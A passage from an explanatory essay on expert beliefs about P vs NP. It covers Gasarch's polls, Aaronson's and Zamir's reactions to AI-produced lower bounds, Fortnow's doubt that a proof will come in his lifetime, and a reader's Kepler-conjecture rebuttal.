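In William Gasarch's polls of theorists, the share who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. Among those who had thought about the problem a great deal, it was 99 percent in 2019. The respondents were self-selected, and all three polls predate the refutation of ETH. The polls also covered only P ≠ NP, and confidence in the stronger claim that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits should be no higher. Williams describes that claim as "strongly believed" but gives no number.

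Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 percent after ETH was refuted, then rose to 96 percent after VP ≠ VNP was proved. The second change raised his odds only from 19 to 1 to 24 to 1, so he treats the algebraic theorem as weak evidence about P versus NP. This fits Fortnow's account of how little carries over.

Aaronson changed his mind much more that autumn about how soon a proof will come. On November 25, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He had just read OpenAI's proof that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, and he had never expected a lower bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. After the element distinctness result, Zamir more cautiously suggested that a chance he had put at 1 percent the day before might now be 5 percent.

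Fortnow disagrees with Aaronson about the timing. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), posted on December 3, he writes that he believes P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He compares setting language models to work on the problem with getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. He expects no proof because he thinks we don't understand computation well enough, and he gives neural networks as an example. He writes that a proof would have to show that "every possible set of weights" fails on a problem like finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network, and then do the same for every other efficient algorithm.

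A reader called Patrick replied that the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, also looked hopeless because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians proved it with methods that did not exist when Kepler stated it. Patrick also argued that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, so a confident prediction about a lifetime is also a prediction about centuries of human work. His reply is a good answer to the claim that there are too many cases, but it doesn't address Fortnow's other point, that nobody has an approach to start from. However, nobody had a superlinear bound for a problem in P before November either.

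Fortnow is writing about P ≠ NP, where one set of weights must work for inputs of every length. A proof that NP is not in P/poly would also have to rule out polynomial-size networks whose weights are chosen separately for each length.
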